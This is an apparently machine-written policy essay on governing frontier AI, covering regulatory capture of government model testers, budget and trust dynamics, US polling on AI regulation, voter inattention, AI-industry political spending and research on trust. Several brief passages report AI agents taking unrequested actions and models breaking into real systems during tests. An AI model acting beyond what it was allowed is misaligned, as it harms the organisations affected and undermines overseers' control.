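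None of this shows that a company has changed a finding, and the British institute has published embarrassing results, including cases of AI agents taking actions that nobody asked for. But dependence on companies still puts pressure on officials, even without explicit threats, because they know they could lose access if they treat a company harshly. Governments could reduce that risk by paying for their own computing power and giving testers a legal right to see models. They could also ban officials from joining a company those officials have just tested, but a long ban might put off the specialists governments most need, who have few other places to work.

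### Whether weak performance and low trust feed each other

Weak oversight might lead to weaker oversight. When an agency fails, the public may trust it less, which could lead legislators to cut its budget and good applicants to work elsewhere. The weakened agency may then fail again. This explanation is plausible, but some of its steps have better evidence than others.

The best-supported claim is that an agency with fewer resources does less. Between 2010 and 2018, Congress cut the budget of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, by about a fifth after inflation. The share of individual tax returns the IRS audited fell by almost half, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2020).

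It is harder to say whether distrust caused those cuts. Republicans in Congress were furious in 2013 when they learned that the IRS had given extra scrutiny to conservative groups, and their anger probably made later cuts easier. But the cuts had begun before the scandal, as part of a wider effort to reduce spending. The OTA's closure is also weak evidence for the loop, because most of the public had no opinion of the agency.

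Failure can even bring an agency more money. The SEC missed repeated warnings about Bernie Madoff's fraud, and Congress then raised its budget from about $900 million in 2008 to about $1.1 billion in 2010. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that Britain had announced a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute. That announcement also followed months of AI security incidents. Legislators' response may depend on whether they think an agency lacked the means to do its job or was itself the problem.

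A government's performance affects how much people trust it, but the effect is hard to isolate. Steven Van de Walle and Geert Bouckaert pointed out in 2003 that trust can also affect how people judge performance, because those who already distrust the government tend to rate its services worse. Few voters have probably heard of CAISI, so even a serious mistake there may affect their trust in the government as a whole more than their trust in the center.

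There is little evidence that low public trust keeps AI researchers out of government, and the pay gap with private companies is a simpler explanation. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis (2021) found that senior US civil servants were more likely to leave when a new President's politics clashed with their agency's, but that is a conflict with political leaders rather than with the public.

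The loop is most plausible if the distrust is among legislators and presidents, because they directly control budgets and appointments. An AI agency could then be in trouble even if the public wanted it to do more. It might also escape the loop without first becoming popular, by convincing a few members of both parties that its work is useful.

### How officials could abuse greater capacity

A more capable government can also do more harm if the wrong people run it. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. After the June order against Fable and Mythos, a member of the House of Lords complained that the White House had gone from no AI regulation to "100% control". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the order may be the start of governments treating AI development as a security matter.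 *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that liberty needs both a capable state and a society strong enough to restrain it.

Government testing of AI carries a particular danger because a model that is good at hacking is useful to the government testing it. The National Security Agency decides which models are dangerously good at hacking, and it also used Mythos before the June order. An agency in that position might keep a newly discovered software flaw secret to exploit it, even though everyone else would be safer if the software's maker fixed it. It might also want to delay a model's release to keep exclusive access for longer.

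Keeping agencies weak would not prevent abuse. Commerce didn't need a large technical staff to take two models offline, only a letter. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, skilled testers could have told the Secretary before the order went out. Technical knowledge tends to make government action more precise, and a narrow order gives officials less room to hurt a company they dislike. But officials can also use test results to justify a bad decision, particularly if the tests are secret.

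Governments can limit this by separating the people who test models from those who issue orders, and by publishing test results unless that would help an attacker. Legislators also have to be able to question the testers. In July 2026 a British parliamentary committee asked to meet the AI Security Institute, and its request "went unconfirmed" for almost two months, according to a letter published by UK Parliament. The Institute then offered a date during a recess, when members would be away. The Institute can't order anyone to do anything, so the delay mainly affected the committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce. A similar delay would be much more serious if the Institute could take a model offline.

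## Whether the public is apathetic, and how opinion reaches elected officials

Legislators decide how much power and money an AI agency gets, and they have more reason to provide both if they think voters care. Polls give little support to the common worry that voters are apathetic about AI and that their apathy leaves companies and officials free to do as they like. Most Americans want slower AI development and more regulation, but they rank AI well below the cost of living, and few of them act on their views in ways a legislator would notice.

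### What Americans want

Throughout 2026, large majorities told pollsters that the government should do more about AI. An early example is *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In the autumn, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) and Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) report two more polls, from Politico and Reuters/Ipsos.

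| Poll | Date | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February to 20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| Politico, in Goddard | Published 16 September | Americans | Is there a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity? | 63% yes |
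| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24 to 28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Political Wire | Published 7 October | US voters | Do the Trump administration and Congress take AI's risks seriously enough? | Most said no, and wanted new regulations |

Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, though the view is more common among Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held it. In other polls, the national figure ranges from half of voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*) to 71% of Americans (a May poll cited by YouGov, 2026).

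Support for stopping AI, as opposed to slowing it, depends heavily on how the question is asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing it until developers had proved it safe. A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four options for what AI companies should do. 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Quinnipiac proposed a milder stop and polled people after a summer of AI break-ins, so one would expect more support for stopping. Support was lower probably because many people will accept a pause if it is the only option but would prefer a slowdown.

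Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to inflate support, because some people agree with whatever an interviewer says. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that in June, 86% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Actual support is probably lower, but it would have to be much lower for an off switch to be unpopular.

Mentioning foreign rivals lowers support for slowing AI development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. But respondents to Politico's poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. Legislators can therefore find a poll to justify voting either for or against a pause.

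Most people seem to have a real opinion about AI, though not a very firm one. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real view and make one up when a pollster calls, because their answers to the same question changed almost at random from one interview to the next. Annenberg's repeat survey in June and July allows a check, since 1,241 people answered both times. A correlation of 0 would mean that their first answers did nothing to predict their second, and 1 would mean that they predicted them perfectly. The correlation was 0.64 for views of AI's effect on the country and 0.55 for views of new data centres nearby.

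Americans also pay some attention to AI. In Annenberg's first survey, 78% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about it. They are also getting angrier, which is evidence against apathy. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

### How much AI matters to voters

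People can want AI regulated without voting on that basis. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In February 2026, 29% named government and political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation. AI was not among the leading answers. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities shortly before the November midterms.

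However, AI is rising quickly from a low level as a public priority. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked people to pick the five issues that the President and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI was then level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

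In the same poll, 66% wanted more regulation of AI. Even if everyone who prioritised AI was among them, at least 45% of Americans wanted more regulation but left AI out of their top five priorities. They resemble the nurse described earlier, who votes based on hospital funding.

Each way of measuring salience has a bias. Gallup's question can miss anyone who would put AI second. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, has also criticised it for confusing an issue's importance with how badly things are going, since people may care about an issue that isn't currently a problem. Questions about AI alone can overstate its salience because respondents don't have to weigh it against other issues. When Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, 77% said extremely or very urgent (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation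 as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Navigator's question makes people choose, so I would trust its 21% more than either of the other results, though it came after a month of alarming news about AI.

Few people have done more about AI than answer a poll. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the AP's story on its own survey, published in Fortune, includes a photograph of "a small group" holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety. Americans do protest in large numbers about other issues. Organisers of the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump in October 2025 put attendance at almost seven million. Letters and calls to legislators would be a better measure of pressure, but Congress publishes no count of what constituents contact it about, so claims that its members hear a lot about AI, or nothing, rest mostly on anecdotes.

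Data centres are the exception. People who would not write to a senator about model testing will go to a council meeting about a data centre near their wells. Opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by less than three points, which could be chance. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 142 local groups in 24 states organising against data centres by early 2025.

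### Why a worried voter may do nothing

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic explanation in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about politics takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so staying uninformed can be perfectly rational. Downs's idea is usually called rational ignorance. In the notation that later writers used, the net benefit to a voter of studying the candidates' AI policies is

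pB − C

where *p* is the chance that this one vote decides the election, *B* is what it is worth to the voter for the better candidate to win, and *C* is the cost of finding out which candidate that is.

Suppose better AI policy is worth $10,000 to a voter, and the reading takes ten hours, which the voter values at $20 an hour. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. With those numbers, *pB* is about a sixtieth of a cent and *C* is $200. Even if the voter thought the election would settle whether AI killed them, and valued their own life at $10 million, *pB* would be only about 17 cents.

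The reading can be worthwhile for a voter who cares about other people. If better policy is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, *B* is $34 billion and *pB* is about $567, which is well above the cost of the reading. But this assumes that ten hours of reading will show which candidate is better. If the reading has only a one in four chance of improving the voter's choice, the expected gain falls to about $142, which is less than the reading costs.

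A low chance is realistic for AI. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", a higher share than in any other area. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI gain little from studying their policies.

Taken literally, Downs's argument also implies that hardly anyone should vote, yet well over 100 million Americans do, many of them out of duty or because they enjoy it. But people who vote out of duty won't necessarily read the 74 pages of the FRONTIER Act.

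Mancur Olson, another economist, extended this reasoning from voters to pressure groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). For example, a safety rule might cost five AI companies $1 billion each and be worth $30 to every American. The public would gain about $10 billion, twice what the companies would lose. Yet each company could justify spending $50 million to defeat the rule, while no citizen would spend more than $30 to defend it. Every citizen would also be better off leaving the work to somebody else. Small groups with a lot at stake therefore tend to organise, while large groups with little at stake per person tend not to.

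Olson's theory explains the imbalance in ordinary lobbying better than it explains AI politics as a whole. AI companies don't all want the same thing, and some rich donors and foundations fear AI enough to fund the other side themselves.

### Business influence when few people are watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan wrote their rules on corporate takeovers. Managers usually got what they wanted. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had nothing to gain from mastering it and relied on the managers' expertise. Much of the work took place in informal committees where business representatives helped draft the rules. Culpepper found that managers had less influence once the public took an interest, as it did in executive pay.

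Much of American AI policy in 2026 looks like quiet politics. The unpublished framework for testing new models is the clearest example. If Culpepper is right, AI companies should find it harder to get the policies they want as more voters see AI as a priority.

The evidence so far is mixed. By late September politicians were talking about AI constantly. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for the government to "pump the brakes" until it had rules and a testing regime (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)). Yet the main federal response that month was the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. Public attention may have pushed the government to act without giving voters much influence over what it did. Even when a subject is widely covered, technical details such as who picks the auditor can get as little public attention as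 takeover law.

### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien offers a more hopeful account of how inattentive voters can steer policy. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), he argues that people don't need to know the details of a policy, only whether they want more or less of it than they are getting. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where *P\** is the level of policy the public prefers, *P* is the current level, and *R* is its demand for more. A thermostat works in the same way, calling for heat when the room is colder than the setting and stopping when it is warm enough. American opinion on defence spending behaved like this. Around 1980 many people wanted more of it, and after President Reagan's build-up many wanted less.

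Suppose AI regulation is measured from 0 to 10, the public prefers 7 and the current level is 2. Demand for more regulation is the difference, 5. If Congress passes a law that raises regulation to 5, demand falls to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. If a serious accident then raises the preferred level to 9, demand rises to 4. Demand should keep growing while models become more alarming and the law stays the same, and it should fall once people notice that the government has acted.

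In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of adults who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In Navigator's polls, the share of people who want more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026.

The expected fall in demand for more regulation has not appeared. In June the President set up voluntary testing and the Commerce Department forced two models offline, but the share of people telling Annenberg there was "too little" regulation was 68% in June and July, compared with 65% before. People may not have noticed these measures, or may not have counted them as regulation. News of AI incidents may also have increased the amount of regulation people want as fast as the actual amount grew.

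Another explanation is the way the polls measure demand. The share of people answering "too little" shows how many want more regulation, but the thermostat model is about how much more they want. In the example above, someone who prefers 7 will say "too little" whether the level is 2 or 5. The polls could miss a large drop in demand until regulation got close to what most people want.

The thermostat also has a weakness that matters for AI, because public demand responds to the policy people think they have, even if they are mistaken. If voters believed the accord was as strict as a law, they would be less likely to demand a law, and companies would keep most of their freedom. Nothing in the October polls suggests this has happened, and demand for regulation was still high a week after the signing.

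### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors began funding political committees before voters had made up their minds about AI. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI instead of separate state laws. Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections.

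On the other side, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First to back candidates who want stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm. Olson's theory does not predict that a company would fund advocacy for its own regulation. Anthropic may think that the rules are right, that they would cost its competitors more, or both.

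Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and then ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Adverts from the committee's network attacked Bores's past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than the RAISE Act. This copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach in 2024, when its main committee spent heavily on adverts that seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. Leading the Future presumably thought an advert against AI safety rules would not win votes, which is some evidence about public opinion. But because the adverts focused on Palantir, the primary could not show what voters thought of the RAISE Act, whoever won.

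The committees' record in other primaries was mixed. In Illinois in March, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina the same month, a committee linked to Public First spent more than $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam. The race was close enough that either the money or Foushee's incumbency could have decided it.

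Democrats won control of Congress in November, but AI is very unlikely to be the reason. Voters had put several other issues first, and neither party had an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When voters trust the parties about equally on an issue, it can't move many votes from one to the other, however strongly people feel about it.

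Data centres may have had more effect on elections. The AP reported before the election that they were a prominent issue in major races. A year earlier, Georgia's voters had replaced two Republicans with Democrats on the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres featured heavily. Those voters held officials to account for a consequence of AI, but they were objecting to the price of power. It is hard to identify any candidate who clearly won or lost because of a position on dangerous models.

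Political money can also influence policy without changing an election result. A state legislator who watched a committee campaign against Bores might decide to sponsor a bill on something other than AI. Neither election returns nor polls would show that decision.

### Whether inattention is reasonable delegation

One reply to the worry about apathy is that citizens elect representatives so that they don't have to follow every issue themselves. Planes, for example, are very safe even though most people have never read an aviation regulation.

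Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made a related argument about Congress in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). Legislators seldom monitor agencies continuously, as a police patrol would. They rely instead on "fire alarms", stepping in when journalists, interest groups or injured constituents complain. Voters can do the same, so on this view a quiet public may only mean that voters have heard no such complaints.

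Fire-alarm oversight, in which officials respond to problems that others report, works if the people close to a problem know about it and can get officials' attention. Hugging Face raised such an alarm in July when it reported the break-in by OpenAI's models. But the Australian government heard nothing about the Medicare breach for months. Only the developer's own staff would be able to see much of what could go wrong during a training run. Delegation is reasonable for aviation partly because plane crashes are impossible to hide and investigators publish their findings.

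Inattentive voters can also have influence because politicians fear what would happen if they started paying attention. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators consider what an opponent could say at the next election. A member of Congress might support an AI bill that few constituents have heard of, to avoid being attacked in an advert after a disaster. This works only if voters can trace the harm to something their representative did. A recorded vote makes that easy, but when the government reviews models by private agreement, there may be no vote to cite.

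Voters who start paying attention to an issue can manage with very little information if they have a good shortcut. Arthur Lupia (1994) studied Californians who voted on five complicated proposals to reform car insurance. Those who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like the well informed. Voters have no equally good shortcut on AI. The parties have not taken clearly different sides, and looking to the AI industry's position is not much use when Anthropic and OpenAI's president are paying for opposing campaigns.

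### People who doubt that officials respond

Some people who look apathetic may think acting would be pointless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he expected driverless trucks to threaten his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. The retired machinist described earlier has a similar view.

Many Americans seem to share his doubts. In March, only 5% told Quinnipiac that the people leading AI development represented their interests. The share who said those people did not rose from 37% to 47% in a year, while the share who said they didn't know enough fell from 54% to 46%. In April, 74% told Pew that the role of money in politics was a very big national problem, the highest share for any problem in the survey (Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time*).

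These figures show that doubt is widespread, but not that it keeps people from speaking up. Testing that would take a survey that asked the same people how much they worry about AI, whether they think officials would listen, and whether they had contacted one. It would also have to separate low political efficacy, the belief that Congress could stop a dangerous model but wouldn't do it for people like them, from fatalism, the belief that nobody can stop it. Theusch added that AI is "going to evolve", which sounds more like fatalism, and most adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected companies to build superhuman AI whatever the public wanted. A reply from a senator might encourage someone with low efficacy to write again, but a fatalist would need to see a government stop something.

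Researchers disagree about how much ordinary citizens' opinions influence policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared American polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the government did. After they accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often. Average citizens often get what they want, but this may be because richer people want it too.

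The richest people with a stake in AI policy are divided, which gives the public a better chance of influencing it than it has on many issues. But it is hard to know whom to pressure. The residents of St. Charles who opposed a data centre knew which council would decide and when it would meet. Someone worried about a training run can write to a member of Congress, but no official clearly has the power to stop it.

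## How trust in institutions affects support for governing AI

Many Americans want the federal government to have power over AI but doubt that it would use that power well. In February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In June, 80% supported letting the government block the release of a risky AI system, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). If the two samples are comparable, at least 47% of Americans held both views.

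Someone might distrust the government and still support AI regulation because they distrust AI companies more, or because they want a law in place for a better government to use later. Low trust could also make people give up on regulation. The effect depends on whom they distrust and what they would lose from the regulation.

### How much people trust governments and companies

In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average 54% did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of AI. The United States came last at 31%, just below Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). Britain was at 39% and Germany at 49%, while Singapore was highest at 81%.

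The American figure depends on the question asked, so the low American ranking is more informative than the exact percentage. In a Pew survey that same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively" and 47% did not.

Americans' distrust extends well beyond AI. Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% of Americans trusted the federal government in 2026. That would rank the United States 31st out of 39 when compared with the countries surveyed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Across the OECD's members, 40% of people trusted their national government and 43% did not, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). People tended to trust the police, courts, local government and civil service considerably more than the national government.

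Trust also varies with the task. In the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), 51% thought their government would be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, but only 42% expected it to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. Some people may therefore trust a government to switch off a model during an attack but not to supervise AI developers for years.

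In the United States, trust depends heavily on who is president. Pew asked the same questions in 2024, under President Biden, and in 2026, under President Trump.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
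| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The total hardly changed because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Democrats seem to have lost what Easton calls specific support, meaning support for the people in office. That support could return with the next Democratic president. Democrats also lost confidence in AI companies while Republicans gained some. Both were judging the same industry, so they may be reacting to how friendly the companies and the administration have become.

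In October, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, according to Navigator Research. We would expect the opposite pattern if confidence in the government were the main reason to support regulation, because Democrats now trust the government less than Republicans do. Some Democrats may be thinking of rules that Congress or the states would write, or that a later president would enforce.

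Navigator Research also asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. The new agency does not exist yet, so it has no record that could have disappointed people.

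Many people have no view about particular disputes between the government and AI companies. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while the Commerce Department's order was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. Asked more generally who should have the final say when the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 16% chose the companies.

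### Four ways in which trust could matter

Trust could affect support for AI regulation in at least four ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

| Why trust might matter | Trust in whom | Effect of low trust |
|---|---|---|
| People support rules that they expect to work | The government | Less support for regulation |
| People want somebody to restrain companies they suspect | AI companies | More support |
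| People who trust institutions in general worry less about new technology | Institutions in general | More support, because AI seems more dangerous |
| People accept personal costs only if they believe the government's promises | The government | Less support for measures that cost them something |

All four can occur in the same person. Suppose a bus driver loses faith in every large institution after a scandal. The driver doubts that an AI agency would catch a dangerous model, but also suspects that AI companies are hiding something and is more worried about AI than before. Nobody could predict from the loss of trust alone whether the driver would now support a pause.

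The psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000) asked people to judge 25 hazards. Those who trusted the authorities responsible for a hazard saw less risk in it, but mainly when they knew little about it. Few voters know much about how a frontier model might cause a disaster, so trust may strongly affect how dangerous they think AI is.

People who trust their government are more optimistic about its own use of AI, according to OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). But countries with high trust are not consistently more optimistic than countries with low trust. This is a reason to be careful about using evidence about individuals to draw conclusions about countries, or the reverse.

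### A survey of American adults in 2023

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how trust relates to support for restricting AI. It uses an online survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, with a sample that matched the census on age, gender, race, education, income and region.

Most of the measures were averages of several answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

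- **Support for a slowdown** combined support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation, with the scoring reversed.
- **Support for bans** covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.
- **Trust in government** combined one direct question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.
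- **Trust in AI companies** combined a direct question with two others: whether developers put safety before profit, and whether they can control every current and future version of an AI.
- **Trust in AI technologies** covered chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.
- **Perceived risk** covered human extinction and harm to the respondent, to other Americans and to future generations.

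The researchers then used regression, which estimates how support varies with one factor among people who are alike on the others. Their first model included the three kinds of trust, and their second added perceived risk. Both accounted for age, gender, race, income, education, political orientation and exposure to AI. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. A coefficient of 0.23 means that support is 0.23 standard deviations higher when trust is one standard deviation higher.

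| | Slowdown, without risk | Slowdown, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

At first sight, this supports the idea that people back regulation when they trust the regulator and oppose it when they trust the industry, though perceived risk matters more than any kind of trust. The effect of trust in government is modest. In the first column, a one-standard-deviation difference in trust, about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, is associated with about 0.36 points more support for a slowdown.

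Even that effect depends largely on how the researchers measured trust. Two of their three questions ask whether governments *can* regulate AI, and someone who thinks governments are dishonest could still answer yes. When Bullock and colleagues kept only the direct question about trust, the coefficients fell to between 0.08 and 0.09. They were still positive and statistically significant, but the one for a slowdown without risk was less than half as large as before. Believing that regulation would work seems to matter more than trusting the government.

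### Why the sign changes

Without controls, the relationship reverses. People who reported more trust in government when asked directly were less likely to support a slowdown (correlation −0.28) or bans (−0.20). With the three-question measure, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.01, too close to zero to mean much.

The reason is that people who trust the government tend to trust everything else too. The direct question had a correlation of 0.68 with trust in AI companies and 0.62 with trust in AI technologies, and both of these go with less support for a slowdown. A rough calculation with the coefficients for the direct question shows how this reverses the sign:

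0.09 + (0.68 × −0.21) + (0.62 × −0.38) ≈ −0.29

The first number is what trust in government contributes when the other kinds of trust are equal. The second and third come from trust in AI companies and AI technologies, which people who trust the government usually have as well. The three numbers add up to almost exactly the correlation in the raw data. The same calculation for the three-question measure gives −0.05, which also matches its raw correlation.

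The positive coefficient therefore means that, of two people with the same opinion of OpenAI and of chatbots, the one who trusts the government more is somewhat more likely to want a slowdown. But among Americans overall, those who trust the government most are, if anything, less keen on a slowdown than the rest.

Neither number measures what would happen if people trusted the government more. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causes with these data. A causal reading could be wrong for several reasons.

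Support might influence trust. Someone who badly wants a ban on superhuman AI has a reason to believe that governments could enforce one.

The controls could also hide part of the effect. Suppose people trust AI companies because they trust the government to watch them. Trust in government would then lower support for a slowdown by making companies look safer, and a regression that holds trust in companies constant would remove this part of the effect. If this alone explained why the controls change the estimate, the raw −0.28 would be closer to the true effect than the +0.09 with controls.

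The survey's wording may also have encouraged similar answers about governments and companies, because it listed both as "parts" of AI systems and asked how much people trusted each. People who tend to agree with any statement would have scored higher on both perceived risk and support for bans, since every question in both sets asked them to agree or disagree. This could explain some of the 0.59 association between the two.

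Finally, the survey is more than three years old. It was conducted when Biden was president and before any AI model had broken into a real company during a test. Democrats trusted the government more than Republicans did then, and the reverse is true now, so a survey today might find different coefficients even if people's underlying psychology were the same.

### Why people who distrust government may want more of it

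Economists noticed a similar puzzle long before the current debate about AI. Countries where people distrust each other, companies and officials tend to have *more* regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers a simple model to explain why.

In the model, people grow up either civic or uncivic, and then may start businesses. A business produces between 0 and 1, or 1/2 on average. An uncivic owner also does harm of *e* to the rest of society, for example through pollution or dangerous products, and this harm is greater than 1. If a share α of people are civic and anyone may open a business, the average result for society is about

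A = 1/2 − (1 − α)e

People can instead vote to require permission from an official. Officials come from the same population and cannot tell civic owners from uncivic ones. A civic official therefore refuses everybody, while an uncivic official sells permission for a bribe. The most profitable bribe turns out to be 1/2. Civic owners refuse to pay, and uncivic ones pay only if their business will produce more than that. A business now opens only if an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official, and the result is

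R = ½(1 − α)²(¾ − e)

Suppose the harm *e* is 2. If everyone is civic, an unregulated economy produces 0.5 and a regulated one produces nothing, so regulation makes people worse off. If nobody is civic, the unregulated economy loses 1.5 and the regulated one loses only 0.625. Every official is then corrupt, but the bribes still keep out half of the harmful businesses. With these numbers, voters do better with regulation once more than about 27% of people are uncivic.

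The authors write, "Government is bad, but business is worse." Distrustful voters can know that officials take bribes and still want them to have more power.

The model also has two stable outcomes. In one, people expect honesty, regulation is light, and there is little reason to become dishonest. In the other, people expect dishonesty, regulation is heavy, and an uncivic person can profit from both paying and collecting bribes.

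The cross-country evidence fits the model fairly well. In a sample of 57 countries, distrust of other people explained about a third of the variation in how many steps it took to open a business legally. The link remained after accounting for income, education and population. Distrust of companies and of civil servants showed a similar link. The link did not hold among poor countries alone, partly because several former communist countries had high distrust and little regulation.

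Within countries, people who distrusted companies leaned more towards the view that the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Distrust of other people had a similar effect, but distrust of civil servants made no clear difference. So demand for government seems to come mostly from distrust of those the government would regulate, and distrust of officials does little to reduce it.

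In a 2006 survey of post-communist countries, people who distrusted their government were 3 percentage points *more* likely to prefer a planned economy, at least in some circumstances, and those who distrusted foreign companies were 8 points more likely. These differences are small and only correlational.

Aghion and colleagues studied whether regulation also affects trust by looking at what happened when communist governments gave up control of their economies. In 2006, 81% of people in these countries said corruption had grown since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, hostility to competition and distrust of civil servants both rose more there than in rich democracies. These countries also went through many other shocks in the 1990s, but Aghion and colleagues found that unemployment, growth and inequality explained less of the change.

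For AI, this suggests that light regulation could increase demand for strict regulation if people see companies doing harm. It also explains how someone could believe the Trump administration plays favourites and still want it to have the power to block a model.

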